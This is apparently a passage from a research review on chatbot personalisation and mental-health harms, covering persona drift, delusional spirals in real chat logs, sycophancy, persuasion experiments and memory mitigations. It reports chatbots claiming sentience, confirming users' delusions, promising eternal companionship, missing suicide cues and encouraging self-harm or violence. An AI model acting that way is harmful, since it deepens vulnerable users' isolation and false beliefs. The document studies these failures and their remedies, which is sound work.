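A model's overall manner can change during a long emotional conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this persona drift in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

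They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and again as its usual self. They averaged the activations for each character and calculated the direction that leads from the other characters to the assistant:

v = average activations as the assistant − average activations as the other characters

The position of any reply along this direction is then

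position = (h · v) / ‖v‖

where h is the reply's average activations. A high value means that the model is close to its usual assistant character. The direction also affects behaviour. Pushing the activations towards the assistant made models less willing to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous role, and pushing them the other way made models more likely to claim to be someone else.

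Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The results only partly fit the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how much this had changed since the model's previous reply. Some of the least assistant-like replies followed messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability. A model may therefore become less assistant-like mainly because the user's messages become more emotional, though its own replies can encourage the user to write that way.

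In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone. Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen. It approved when the user talked of going off-grid. When the user said they would never speak to anyone else again, it replied, "I will be with you forever." It also missed a possible reference to suicide. When the researchers replayed the user's messages while keeping Qwen's activations within the assistant's normal range, Qwen still offered comfort but encouraged contact with other people.

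Qwen's promise of lifelong companionship counts as unintended personalisation because the model adapted to one person's isolation in a way its developers had not intended. It would have been very unlikely to make that promise to someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Drift in a philosophical discussion about AI may not count, because the model may be responding to the subject rather than the person.

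Distance from the assistant character is an imperfect measure of harm. Lu and colleagues followed role-playing openings with harmful questions. When a model's reply to the opening was further from the assistant character, its next answer tended to be more harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon was especially harmful. The study didn't include any leading commercial models, and its simulated users may have escalated more readily than people would.

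### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines real conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and others were referred by journalists. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o was the most common model among those the researchers could identify.

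The researchers read samples of the logs, defined 28 types of message and had Gemini 3 Flash label all the messages. Its labels matched the majority view of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some types, and barely better than chance for messages in which chatbots misrepresented their abilities.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another in effect built a memory feature by having the chatbot write a text to preserve its personality, then pasting that text into new conversations.

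The chatbots responded unreliably in a crisis. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in another.

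After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Such messages may keep people talking, but someone already absorbed in a conversation is also more likely to send one.

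Moore and colleagues caution that their sample is small and self-selected, that they had no official diagnoses, and that their results are correlations. They excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it is hard to interpret their finding that over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, especially since they counted summaries of what the user had just said as sycophancy.

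### About 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns among ordinary users. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, a consumer chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors. To protect privacy, they used language models instead of human readers. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter out irrelevant conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the rest on scales from "none" to "severe".

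| Sign in the conversation | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe dependence on the chatbot | More than 1 in 10,000 |

"Severe potential" means, for example, that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. The chatbot usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof that people were spying on the users, who then made larger claims and asked it to confirm those too.

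Some users who depended heavily on Claude consulted it before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% in software development. This potential was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, dependent or attached to the chatbot. However, the same model rated both the users and the risk from the same transcripts, so one rating could have influenced the other.

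The rates are approximate. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they would have missed anyone who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it, and they think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low as a result.

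Errors could also occur in the other direction. A transcript can show that a user accepted what the chatbot said, but seldom whether that was false. Some people who say they are being followed are right. In *When AI Colludes*, a clinician's commentary, Tahseen (2026) cautions that the study can't directly confirm distorted belief or harm.

This study and the one by Moore and colleagues both document answers that fitted the user's beliefs. Neither varied what the chatbot knew about the user, so they can't show how much stored or inferred personal information contributed to those answers.

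### Can user and chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs?

Several researchers have proposed that delusions can grow through a loop. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as plausible, the user becomes more certain and says more, and the chatbot builds on the new details. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that three chatbot tendencies combine to drive this loop: copying the user's language, sycophancy, and creating content from the user's ideas and history. In one case from press reports, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a restaurant receipt, and the chatbot claimed to find references to his mother and a former girlfriend.

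Tahseen compares this to what psychiatrists call collusion, in which a clinician accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it. A clinician can observe the patient and talk to relatives, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word. A saved note of the suspicion could make this worse. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that such loops may affect even people who use chatbots mainly for practical tasks, but they offer no new data.

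Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested the idea on logs from 19 people, again drawn largely from the Human Line Project. A language model labelled whether each of 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, using

influence = β × Σ e^(−λn)

The sum covers all earlier delusional messages from one side, and n is the number of turns since each one. β is the strength of the influence and λ is the rate at which it fades, so it halves every ln 2 / λ turns. The influence is measured in log-odds, so an influence of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by e, or about 2.7.

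| Path of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but this effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, and by itself would raise the chance of a delusional chatbot message from a typical baseline of about 7% to about 19%. The chatbot's average influence on the user was much smaller, and would raise the chance of a delusional user message from about 5% to 7%.

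A chatbot can influence itself because its replies become part of the context for every later reply. Sycophancy may lead it to endorse a false belief at first, but it may then repeat the endorsement because it is already in the context, even if the user no longer pushes for agreement.

The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports a two-way loop but doesn't prove one. The chatbot's messages help predict the user's, but something else could drive both, such as a sleepless night or a change of subject. The labels could also create part of the pattern. The labelling model processed each message together with the three before it, so one delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would give stronger evidence, but that deliberately provoking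 long delusional episodes would be unethical.

### Illness, heavy use and selection

Some of these people might have developed delusions without a chatbot. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Augustin and colleagues distinguish between people whose existing symptoms get worse and people with no previous illness who develop new symptoms. Most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear which group a person belongs to. In one case report they summarise, a patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to the chatbot, and either could explain the relapse.

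A chatbot could still harm someone who is already ill, because its encouragement could make a mild delusion more severe. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Augustin and colleagues put at about half a million people. That figure includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT, so it is not a count of people the chatbot has harmed.

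The effect of heavy use is harder to separate from the effect of what the chatbot says. The people in Mehta and colleagues' study had exchanged an average of over 20,000 messages each. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report of a man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot. That much use can leave someone with less sleep and less time with other people, and lack of sleep is itself a risk factor for psychosis. Heavy use could also be a symptom, since a person in a manic state may write all night. A fair test would compare equally heavy users whose chatbots differ in how readily they endorse false beliefs.

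Selection bias affects nearly all the detailed evidence. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which only seven focused on psychosis or delusions. They warn that press reports and lawsuits are not representative and do not prove causation. If a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor, the conversation is unlikely to end up in court or in a newspaper. The 19 logs can therefore show how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often chatbots respond badly to people with delusions.

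The Claude.ai analysis largely avoids this problem because it sampled ordinary conversations at random. But its rates are per conversation, and the risk per person could be quite different. Far more than one user in 1,300 would have an affected conversation over a year if these conversations were spread thinly across many users, but the share of users affected could be much smaller if a few people accounted for most of them.

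## What does personalisation do to the people who receive it?

The chat logs of people in crisis show how badly a conversation can go, but they don't show how much the chatbot's knowledge of the user contributed. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that knows about them or one that doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues did this over five days with two kinds of personalisation, whereas most earlier experiments had tested only one.

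### Five days of relationship advice

The 992 participants each talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. On the first day they described what they valued in a healthy relationship, and on the fifth they planned a difficult conversation with someone in their life. Beforehand, everyone had filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, work, hobbies and recent life events. There were three groups:

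- In the control group, the chatbot knew only what the participant typed that day.
- In the memory group, it also had a summary of the participant's earlier sessions, which the researchers updated after each one.
- In the survey group, it had a summary of the questionnaire from the first day.

In the memory and survey groups, the researchers also told the chatbot how to personalise. It was supposed to use only relevant details, work them in without announcing them, avoid returning to the same one, and not speculate about traits the participant hadn't stated. On a seven-point scale, participants in these two groups rated their chatbots 0.80 and 0.94 points higher for personalisation than the control group rated theirs.

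After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot, and rated the conversation in other ways. The researchers analysed the ratings with a model that, leaving out differences between individuals, looks like this:

rating = a + b·t + c·G + d·(G × t)

Here t is the number of sessions the participant had already completed, and G is 1 for a personalised chatbot and 0 for the control. So b is the change per session in the control group, c is the gap between the groups on the first day, and d is the extra change per session with personalisation.

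| Rating after each session | Rise per session, control (b) | Extra rise, memory (d) | Extra rise, survey (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| How intimate or deep the conversation was | 0.11 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness | 0.14 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Willingness to act on the advice | 0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days, with or without personal data. Perceived competence also rose at a similar rate in all three groups. The only statistically significant extra rise in the table is the last one, for willingness to act on advice in the survey group.

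Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. The margin of error on these differences is about a quarter of a point, so the trial doesn't rule out a small effect of personalisation. But even the largest effect consistent with the data would be about half the size of the rise in closeness in the control group.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. This is plausible but less certain than the finding about personalisation, because they randomised the personal data but not the exposure, and everyone used a chatbot during the week. The topics also seem to have come in the same order for everyone, which may have contributed to the rise. Planning a real conversation may feel more intimate than describing an ideal relationship, however often someone has used the chatbot.

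### What the planned tests found

The researchers had registered their main tests in advance, so they could not pick outcomes after seeing the data. These tests found no effect of either kind of personalisation on closeness, over-reliance, self-reported disclosure or regret about sharing information.

To test over-reliance, the researchers asked participants on the last day to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised a bonus for valid ones. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. On average, participants in the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than those in the control group, and participants in the survey group accepted 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

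Everyone in this test saw the same suggestions, so it shows whether a week with a personalised chatbot makes people trust an AI's ideas in general, not whether they trust tailored advice too much. Some of the "impossible" uses are actually possible. For example, a magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle, so accepting that suggestion doesn't indicate over-reliance.

One planned test did find a difference. At the end of the trial, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this, that a chatbot drawing on questionnaire data feels recognisably like a machine, so people are less inclined to see it as a replacement for a human adviser.

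Disclosure is harder to interpret, because people's reports and their messages gave different results. Participants in the three groups rated their conversations as about equally intimate. But when a language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that people revealed, the count rose faster in the memory group. The average was 3.34 in that group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This analysis was exploratory, and it gave a preference for red wine the same weight as a painful memory. The result is a reason to test whether memory leads people to reveal more without realising it, but it is not good evidence of that effect.

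The paper's reported regressions show no statistically significant difference in regret with the survey version (0.14 points) or in creepiness with memory (0.19 points). They therefore don't support a figure caption in the paper, which suggests that the survey version may have increased regret and that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy.

### Less willing to take advice on the first day

After each session, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, agreement was 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the control group, and 0.34 points lower in the memory group.

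Memory can't explain the memory group's result, because on the first day there were no earlier sessions to draw on. The chatbot had no more information about its users than the control group's did, but it did have the instructions to personalise, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain the gap. In their discussion, they suggest instead that people were put off by a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon. This could apply to the survey group, but it fits the memory group only if the chatbot acted as though it had information it lacked.

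The instructions may have encouraged this. According to them, the chatbot had plenty of information about the person, so it should rarely give a reply that would suit anybody. A model that follows this instruction without any personal data might give advice that is too specific for the information it has.

As printed in the paper, the personalised chatbots' instructions also include a line about matching the user's tone and not escalating emotions. The control version has no such line, although the researchers write that they added this kind of guidance for every group after their pilot. If the printed versions are complete, this difference could also have contributed to the gap.

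Jain and colleagues' results on sycophancy had a similar problem, because they gave the model personality profiles and told it to use them. In both studies, some of the apparent effect of personal data may come from the instruction to personalise.

By the fifth day, the gap in willingness to act on advice had roughly halved in the survey group, to about 0.2 points, and had shrunk only slightly in the memory group. These results are also exploratory, but they provide no evidence that personalisation made people more willing to follow the chatbot's advice.

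### When the argument is about your own life

The trial recorded what people thought of the chatbot and whether they intended to take its advice, but not what they decided about their relationships. *Annie, Are You Okay?* measured decisions directly, though only hypothetical ones. 240 US adults who had invested in the stock market ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again.

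The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. They varied two kinds of personalisation separately. With context-based personalisation, the AI connected its arguments to the participant's job, income, household, age or values. With style-based personalisation, it matched its writing style to the participant's personality. The evidence about the companies stayed the same.

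To measure how far a participant was from the AI's ranking, the researchers added up how many places each company would have to move:

distance = Σ |position in the participant's ranking − position in the AI's ranking|

If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, then A and B are each one place away from the AI's ranking, so the distance is 2. The maximum distance is 4. Movement towards the AI's ranking is the distance before the conversation minus the distance after it.

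| Outcome | Without context | With context | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Perceived influence of the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |

Context clearly affected people's decisions, and they felt more influenced. But they didn't rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, likeable, intelligent or correct. Style had no significant effect on any of the eight measures of how people saw the AI. It may have made people somewhat more likely to change their ranking, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

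If personal arguments can change people's decisions while barely changing their opinion of the chatbot, a study that relies mainly on ratings, like the five-day trial, could miss the effect. People can also notice the influence and still go along with it.

However, the set-up made participants easy to influence. The researchers chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order, so participants had little reason to keep their initial ranking. No money was at stake. The AI had to defend its assigned ranking throughout, and with context-based personalisation, every reply had to mention a fact about the participant's life. A chatbot that only occasionally mentions someone's job may have much less influence.

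Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's view by about the same amount with and without context. Some of the extra changes in participants' rankings may therefore have been swaps between companies they considered almost equal.

The comparison between context and style isn't quite fair either. Personalising by context raised participants' ratings of how tailored the recommendations were from 3.39 to 5.57, while matching their style raised the corresponding rating only from 4.72 to 5.23. A more noticeable style match might have had more effect.

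### Matching opinions and personalities

A chatbot can also suit a user by expressing views they share. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk to a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. The chatbot argued for or against the motion, in either an extroverted or an introverted manner. The researchers assigned its stance and manner at random, so it matched some participants and not others.

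People who shared the chatbot's opinion found it more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Matching personalities had little effect. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, and introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. In a direct comparison, trust rose by 0.22 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closer agreement in opinion, and fell by 0.07 for each standard deviation of closer match in personality.

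Participants thought the chatbot that agreed with them was more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this is expected, since someone who already agrees has less distance to move. Chance could also contribute. People who happen to give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time, which looks like persuasion by the disagreeing chatbot. No group answered twice without a conversation in between, so it is unclear how much of the change this explains.

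A chatbot's agreement can do harm even when it doesn't change anyone's position. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it left people more convinced that they had been right in a dispute.

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments on personalised persuasion found only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation.

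The researchers personalised the models by putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the instructions, by training models on conversations that included personal details, or by using a reward model with access to those details to choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

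Other changes had much larger effects. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence instead added another 2.29 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.50 points apart. The personalisation effect is real, but it is about a twentieth of the 8.34 points achieved with the simple instruction.

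One reason may be that conversation already allows a good deal of tailoring. A model without personal data can still respond to the objections the user raises, and conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message it had written. The comparison was therefore between a model given some facts about the user in advance and one that could pick up the most useful facts during the conversation.

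This result and *Annie, Are You Okay?* conflict less than they seem to. A slight push may be enough to change how someone ranks three similar stocks, but the same push would barely move a rating on a 100-point scale of agreement. The tailoring also differed. An investor's income and household directly affect how much risk they should take, whereas a voter's age may have little to do with a policy's merits.

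### Better work with a personalised assistant

These experiments mostly looked for harm or undue influence, but people usually want personalisation because they expect it to help. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, tested whether it does. They asked 331 people with experience in marketing, design or product work to write a campaign for a fictional start-up selling lab-grown meat. Some used a generic AI assistant, some used one that had a summary of their personality, their thinking style and an interview about how they worked, and some used a partially personalised version.

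An AI judge rated campaigns 0.59 points higher when people had used the fully personalised assistant. The judge's scores correlated well with human experts' scores (r = 0.72), and the advantage persisted when other models judged the campaigns. It disappeared when the judge scored the campaigns against criteria for an unrelated task, so the higher ratings weren't simply due to more polished writing.

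Participants also sent about two fewer messages on average and reported more trust in the assistant and more confidence. They were slightly less critical of its suggestions, but the difference was not significant. Trust did not explain the improvement in quality. The assistant seems to have helped mainly by directing people's attention and supporting their reasoning.

The evidence on creativity is weaker. Kelley and colleagues scored a campaign as more creative the less it resembled the average campaign. There was no overall gain, with the personalised group averaging 52.3 and the generic group 53.7. Personalisation increased creativity only among the best third of campaigns. Because it also affected which campaigns reached that third, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups within it are comparable. The researchers also excluded 65 people who had used another AI tool, and people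 with the less helpful assistant had more reason to use one.

Even with those reservations, the improvement in quality is a benefit, and it came from the kind of information that can also cause problems. A summary of someone's psychology could help an assistant support their weak points, but it could also lead the assistant to mention their anxiety when answering an unrelated question about GDP.

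The study also found that about 90% of people with a personalised or partially personalised assistant thought it was tailored to their preferences, but so did 72.4% of those with the generic one. This may be another reason why experiments find small differences. If most of the control group already feels that the chatbot is adapting to them, real personalisation can make little difference to how people feel.

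### Why large changes in answers can have small effects on people

In benchmarks, a profile can nearly halve the number of useful options in an answer, or sharply increase agreement with the user. The effects on people are mostly much smaller. Both can be true because a change in an answer has to pass through several steps before it affects anybody.

The person has to read the part that changed, care about it and act on it. In the earlier mortgage example, Daniel's saved note raised the share of answers recommending a fixed rate from 55% to 85%. Suppose that only one person in five lets the chatbot's recommendation decide the matter. Then

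change in decisions = 30 percentage points × 0.2 = 6 percentage points

A researcher would need about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 6-point difference in what people choose. The five-day trial had 992 people in total. The difference in the AI's answers is easier to detect, and a developer could see it after a few hundred test runs.

Averages can also hide effects on some users. If a chatbot's memory made one person in ten feel a full point closer to it and left the others unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, too little for the trial to detect. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on average, but the trial's estimates imply that this rate varied between participants, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those rates follow a bell curve, about a third of participants felt less close to the chatbot as the week went on. This shows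 how much variation an average can hide, but it isn't evidence that personalisation affected people differently.

Benchmark designers also choose questions that are likely to make a model misuse personal information, whereas Akbulut and colleagues instructed their model to use it with restraint. Relationship advice depends on personal details that people supply as they talk, so the control group's chatbot could have learned most of what it needed by the end of a 15-minute conversation.

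A small average effect can still matter if many people are exposed to it. In the financial advice study by Choukhmane and colleagues, the 5% gap in simulated wealth built up because the simulated investors followed slightly different recommendations for decades. A five-day trial could not detect an effect that builds up over decades. Real investors may follow the advice less faithfully than the simulated ones did.

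### Deliberate and accidental tailoring

These studies tailored the answers on purpose, except for the experiment on opinions and personality, where participants got a match by chance. Participants knowingly supplied the information, which was mostly accurate and relevant to the task. The evidence therefore applies only indirectly to a chatbot that guesses Ruth's age from her writing or retrieves an old note about Daniel's bill.

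Accidental tailoring could have less effect than deliberate tailoring. A stray reference to an old hobby is less convincing than an argument built around someone's income, and the user may ignore it. Accidental tailoring could also do more damage, since the information may be wrong. In the five-day trial, the chatbot was instructed not to guess, so the results don't show how wrong guesses affect users.

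The stock experiment is closest to Daniel's situation, because the facts stayed the same and only their connection to the person's life changed. Nobody has told Daniel's chatbot to promote fixed rates, but if the saved note makes it present the same mortgage facts as a matter of avoiding worry, it may push him towards one each time he asks.

A model can also come to share a user's opinions by accident. Eder and colleagues point out that this can happen through its memory of past conversations or through training on people's ratings. After five minutes at most, their participants preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, so users may well welcome this unintended personalisation instead of reporting it as a fault.

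## What reduces the risks, and what does it cost?

The simplest remedy is to give the model no stored information about the user, but it then does badly on questions that depend on that information. A more selective remedy is worth using only if it prevents many of the mistakes that stored information causes and keeps most of the benefit.

Developers can reduce the risks when the product saves a note, when it adds notes to the context, or when the model uses them to write an answer. Users can also limit the information a chatbot has about them, if they can find out what it has.

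### Saving fewer notes

A product can check each fact before storing it. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes a simple gate that prompts a language model to keep lasting information, such as a recurring goal, and drop anything trivial or one-off. Another version also includes the amount of space left in the prompt, since each stored fact takes up space that another could have used.

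This gate would probably drop "User can't pay the gas bill until Friday" but keep "User is worried about money", which sounds like a lasting trait. Its only input is the fact itself, so it can't detect that Daniel's note came from a single late bill. It may also drop something that matters later, which the user then has to repeat.

Dash and colleagues estimated how much personal data ChatGPT keeps out of its notes by selecting what to save. They had open models imitate its note-taking and write a note for every message in their test set. Between 32% and 35% of these notes contained personal data, compared with 28% of the notes ChatGPT had saved. The comparison is rough because the researchers had already removed many messages that GPT-4o had classified as free of personal data.

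### Sorting the notes

Products often give the model everything they have saved as one unsorted list of notes. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model group the notes under headings such as health, employment and finance before the chatbot read them, without changing the notes' content. One version used 11 fixed headings, and another let the sorting model add its own, such as "family".

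They tested seven models on the questions from Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark. For comparison, they tried retrieval with a threshold, which gives the model only notes whose similarity to the question exceeds 0.5.

| How the model received the notes | Misused irrelevant notes | Failed to use helpful notes properly |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | About 50.5% | 24.4% |
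| Flexible headings | About 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Retrieval with a threshold | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced misuse in every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average, and didn't make helpful notes less useful. The threshold cut misuse by more than half, but it also kept most of the helpful notes away from the model.

Sorting should help Nadia more than Daniel. Her break-up would go under romantic matters, and her question about a promotion under employment. Daniel's worry about money and his mortgage question would both go under finance, and the shared heading might even make the note look more relevant. Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting worked best when the note and the question each belonged clearly to one area of life. They tested at most 16 notes per question, and a real account could have hundreds.

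Sorting the list hardly changed sycophancy. Models failed 96.5% of those questions with the unsorted list and about 95% with the sorted ones. A heading identifies an opinion's topic but gives the model no reason to disagree with the opinion.

### Having the model check first

Another approach leaves the personal information in the context but instructs the model to assess whether the question requires it before answering. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on five models that had both a profile and retrieved conversations.

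The effect differed greatly between the three faults. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the loss caused by personal information the extra step recovered:

share recovered = (score with the step − score without it) / (score with no user data − score without the step)

These are the averages for the five models, calculated from the published scores:

| Measure (higher is better) | No user data | Personal data, no step | Personal data, with step | Share recovered |
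|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personalisation | 99.9 | 52.9 | 90.8 | 81% |
| Useful-item recall | 80.5 | 35.1 | 43.2 | 18% |
| Avoiding sycophantic bias | 81.3 | 12.0 | 40.3 | 41% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation rose from 15.6 to 91.0. GPT-5.4-mini's useful-item recall rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, far below the 86.5 it reached with no user data. The sycophancy figure is the least reliable of the three, because some models scored poorly on it even without personal information.

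Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that personal information changes which options a model considers and what it tries to achieve, as well as what it mentions. A model can easily recognise and leave out an unnecessary mention, such as a reference to someone's police career in an answer about GDP. A suggestion left out because of personal information is harder to catch, because nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

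Another, simpler explanation is that Daniel's circumstances really are relevant when he asks how to earn extra money. A model's check for relevance may correctly find that they are, and the model then writes the same narrow list. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the second suggests a different remedy. A model could first write a general answer without seeing the profile, and a second step could then reorder the suggestions without removing any. General answers contained about 80% of the useful options. This two-step method would take longer and produce longer answers, and the experiment didn't test it.

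They also didn't report whether the extra step made models ignore details that mattered. *OP-Bench* gives some idea of that drawback. It tested five methods that act after the system retrieves memories and before the model answers. Three had the model judge whether the memories were relevant, and two condensed them. The methods that were best at reducing over-personalisation improved GPT-4o-mini's score by up to 20%, but lowered its performance on a separate recall test by up to 8.5%. The others kept recall steady and improved the score by 6.7% at most.

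Losing some recall for a larger reduction in misuse may be worthwhile in a product that mostly answers factual questions, but much of the problem would remain. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory and 40.5 with the memory system MemU. A 20% improvement would raise the lower score to about 49.

### A reminder about harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* tests a more specific check against intent legitimation, using GPT-4o mini with three memory systems. The check looks for memories that might seem to justify a harmful request. It leaves them in place but adds a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse or soften anything unsafe.

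| Memory system | Unsafe answers without reminder | Unsafe answers with reminder | Relative change in recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | +1.7% |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | −1.9% |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | −18.6% |

With MemOS and MemU, the reminder reduced unsafe answers while barely lowering recall. With A-Mem, it helped less and lowered recall much more, perhaps because the systems store memories in different formats.

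In two of the three systems, the rate fell below the model's 23.1% without memory. The reminder must therefore do more than cancel the effect of the memories, and it probably makes the model more cautious in general. That could be a problem for the nurse who asks which doses of a drug are dangerous. The test measured unsafe answers and recall, but not how often the model refused people it should have helped.

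### Removing the signal for a trait

Checking notes does nothing for Ruth's first mortgage question, where the model may have guessed her age from her writing. Yan and colleagues tried to suppress such guesses inside the model. To get a direction v for one trait, they averaged the changes in activations that its cues caused across many conversations, and took out the part that overlapped with a second trait. They then altered the activations h while the model wrote its answer:

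h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here v has length 1, and α sets the strength of the intervention, which multiplies the signal in the activations by (1 − α). Setting α = 1 removes the signal. At α = 5, the strongest setting in the study, the signal is reversed and four times its original size.

That setting produced the clearest results. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the share of recommended films associated with the user's race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues, and by 9.2 points in those with gender cues. Doing the same with a random direction made almost no difference. The intervention also moved the film plots up to 9.2 times as far as telling Qwen to ignore demographics did. In Mistral 7B, that instruction sometimes moved the recommendations the wrong way.

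General ability declined slightly, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5.

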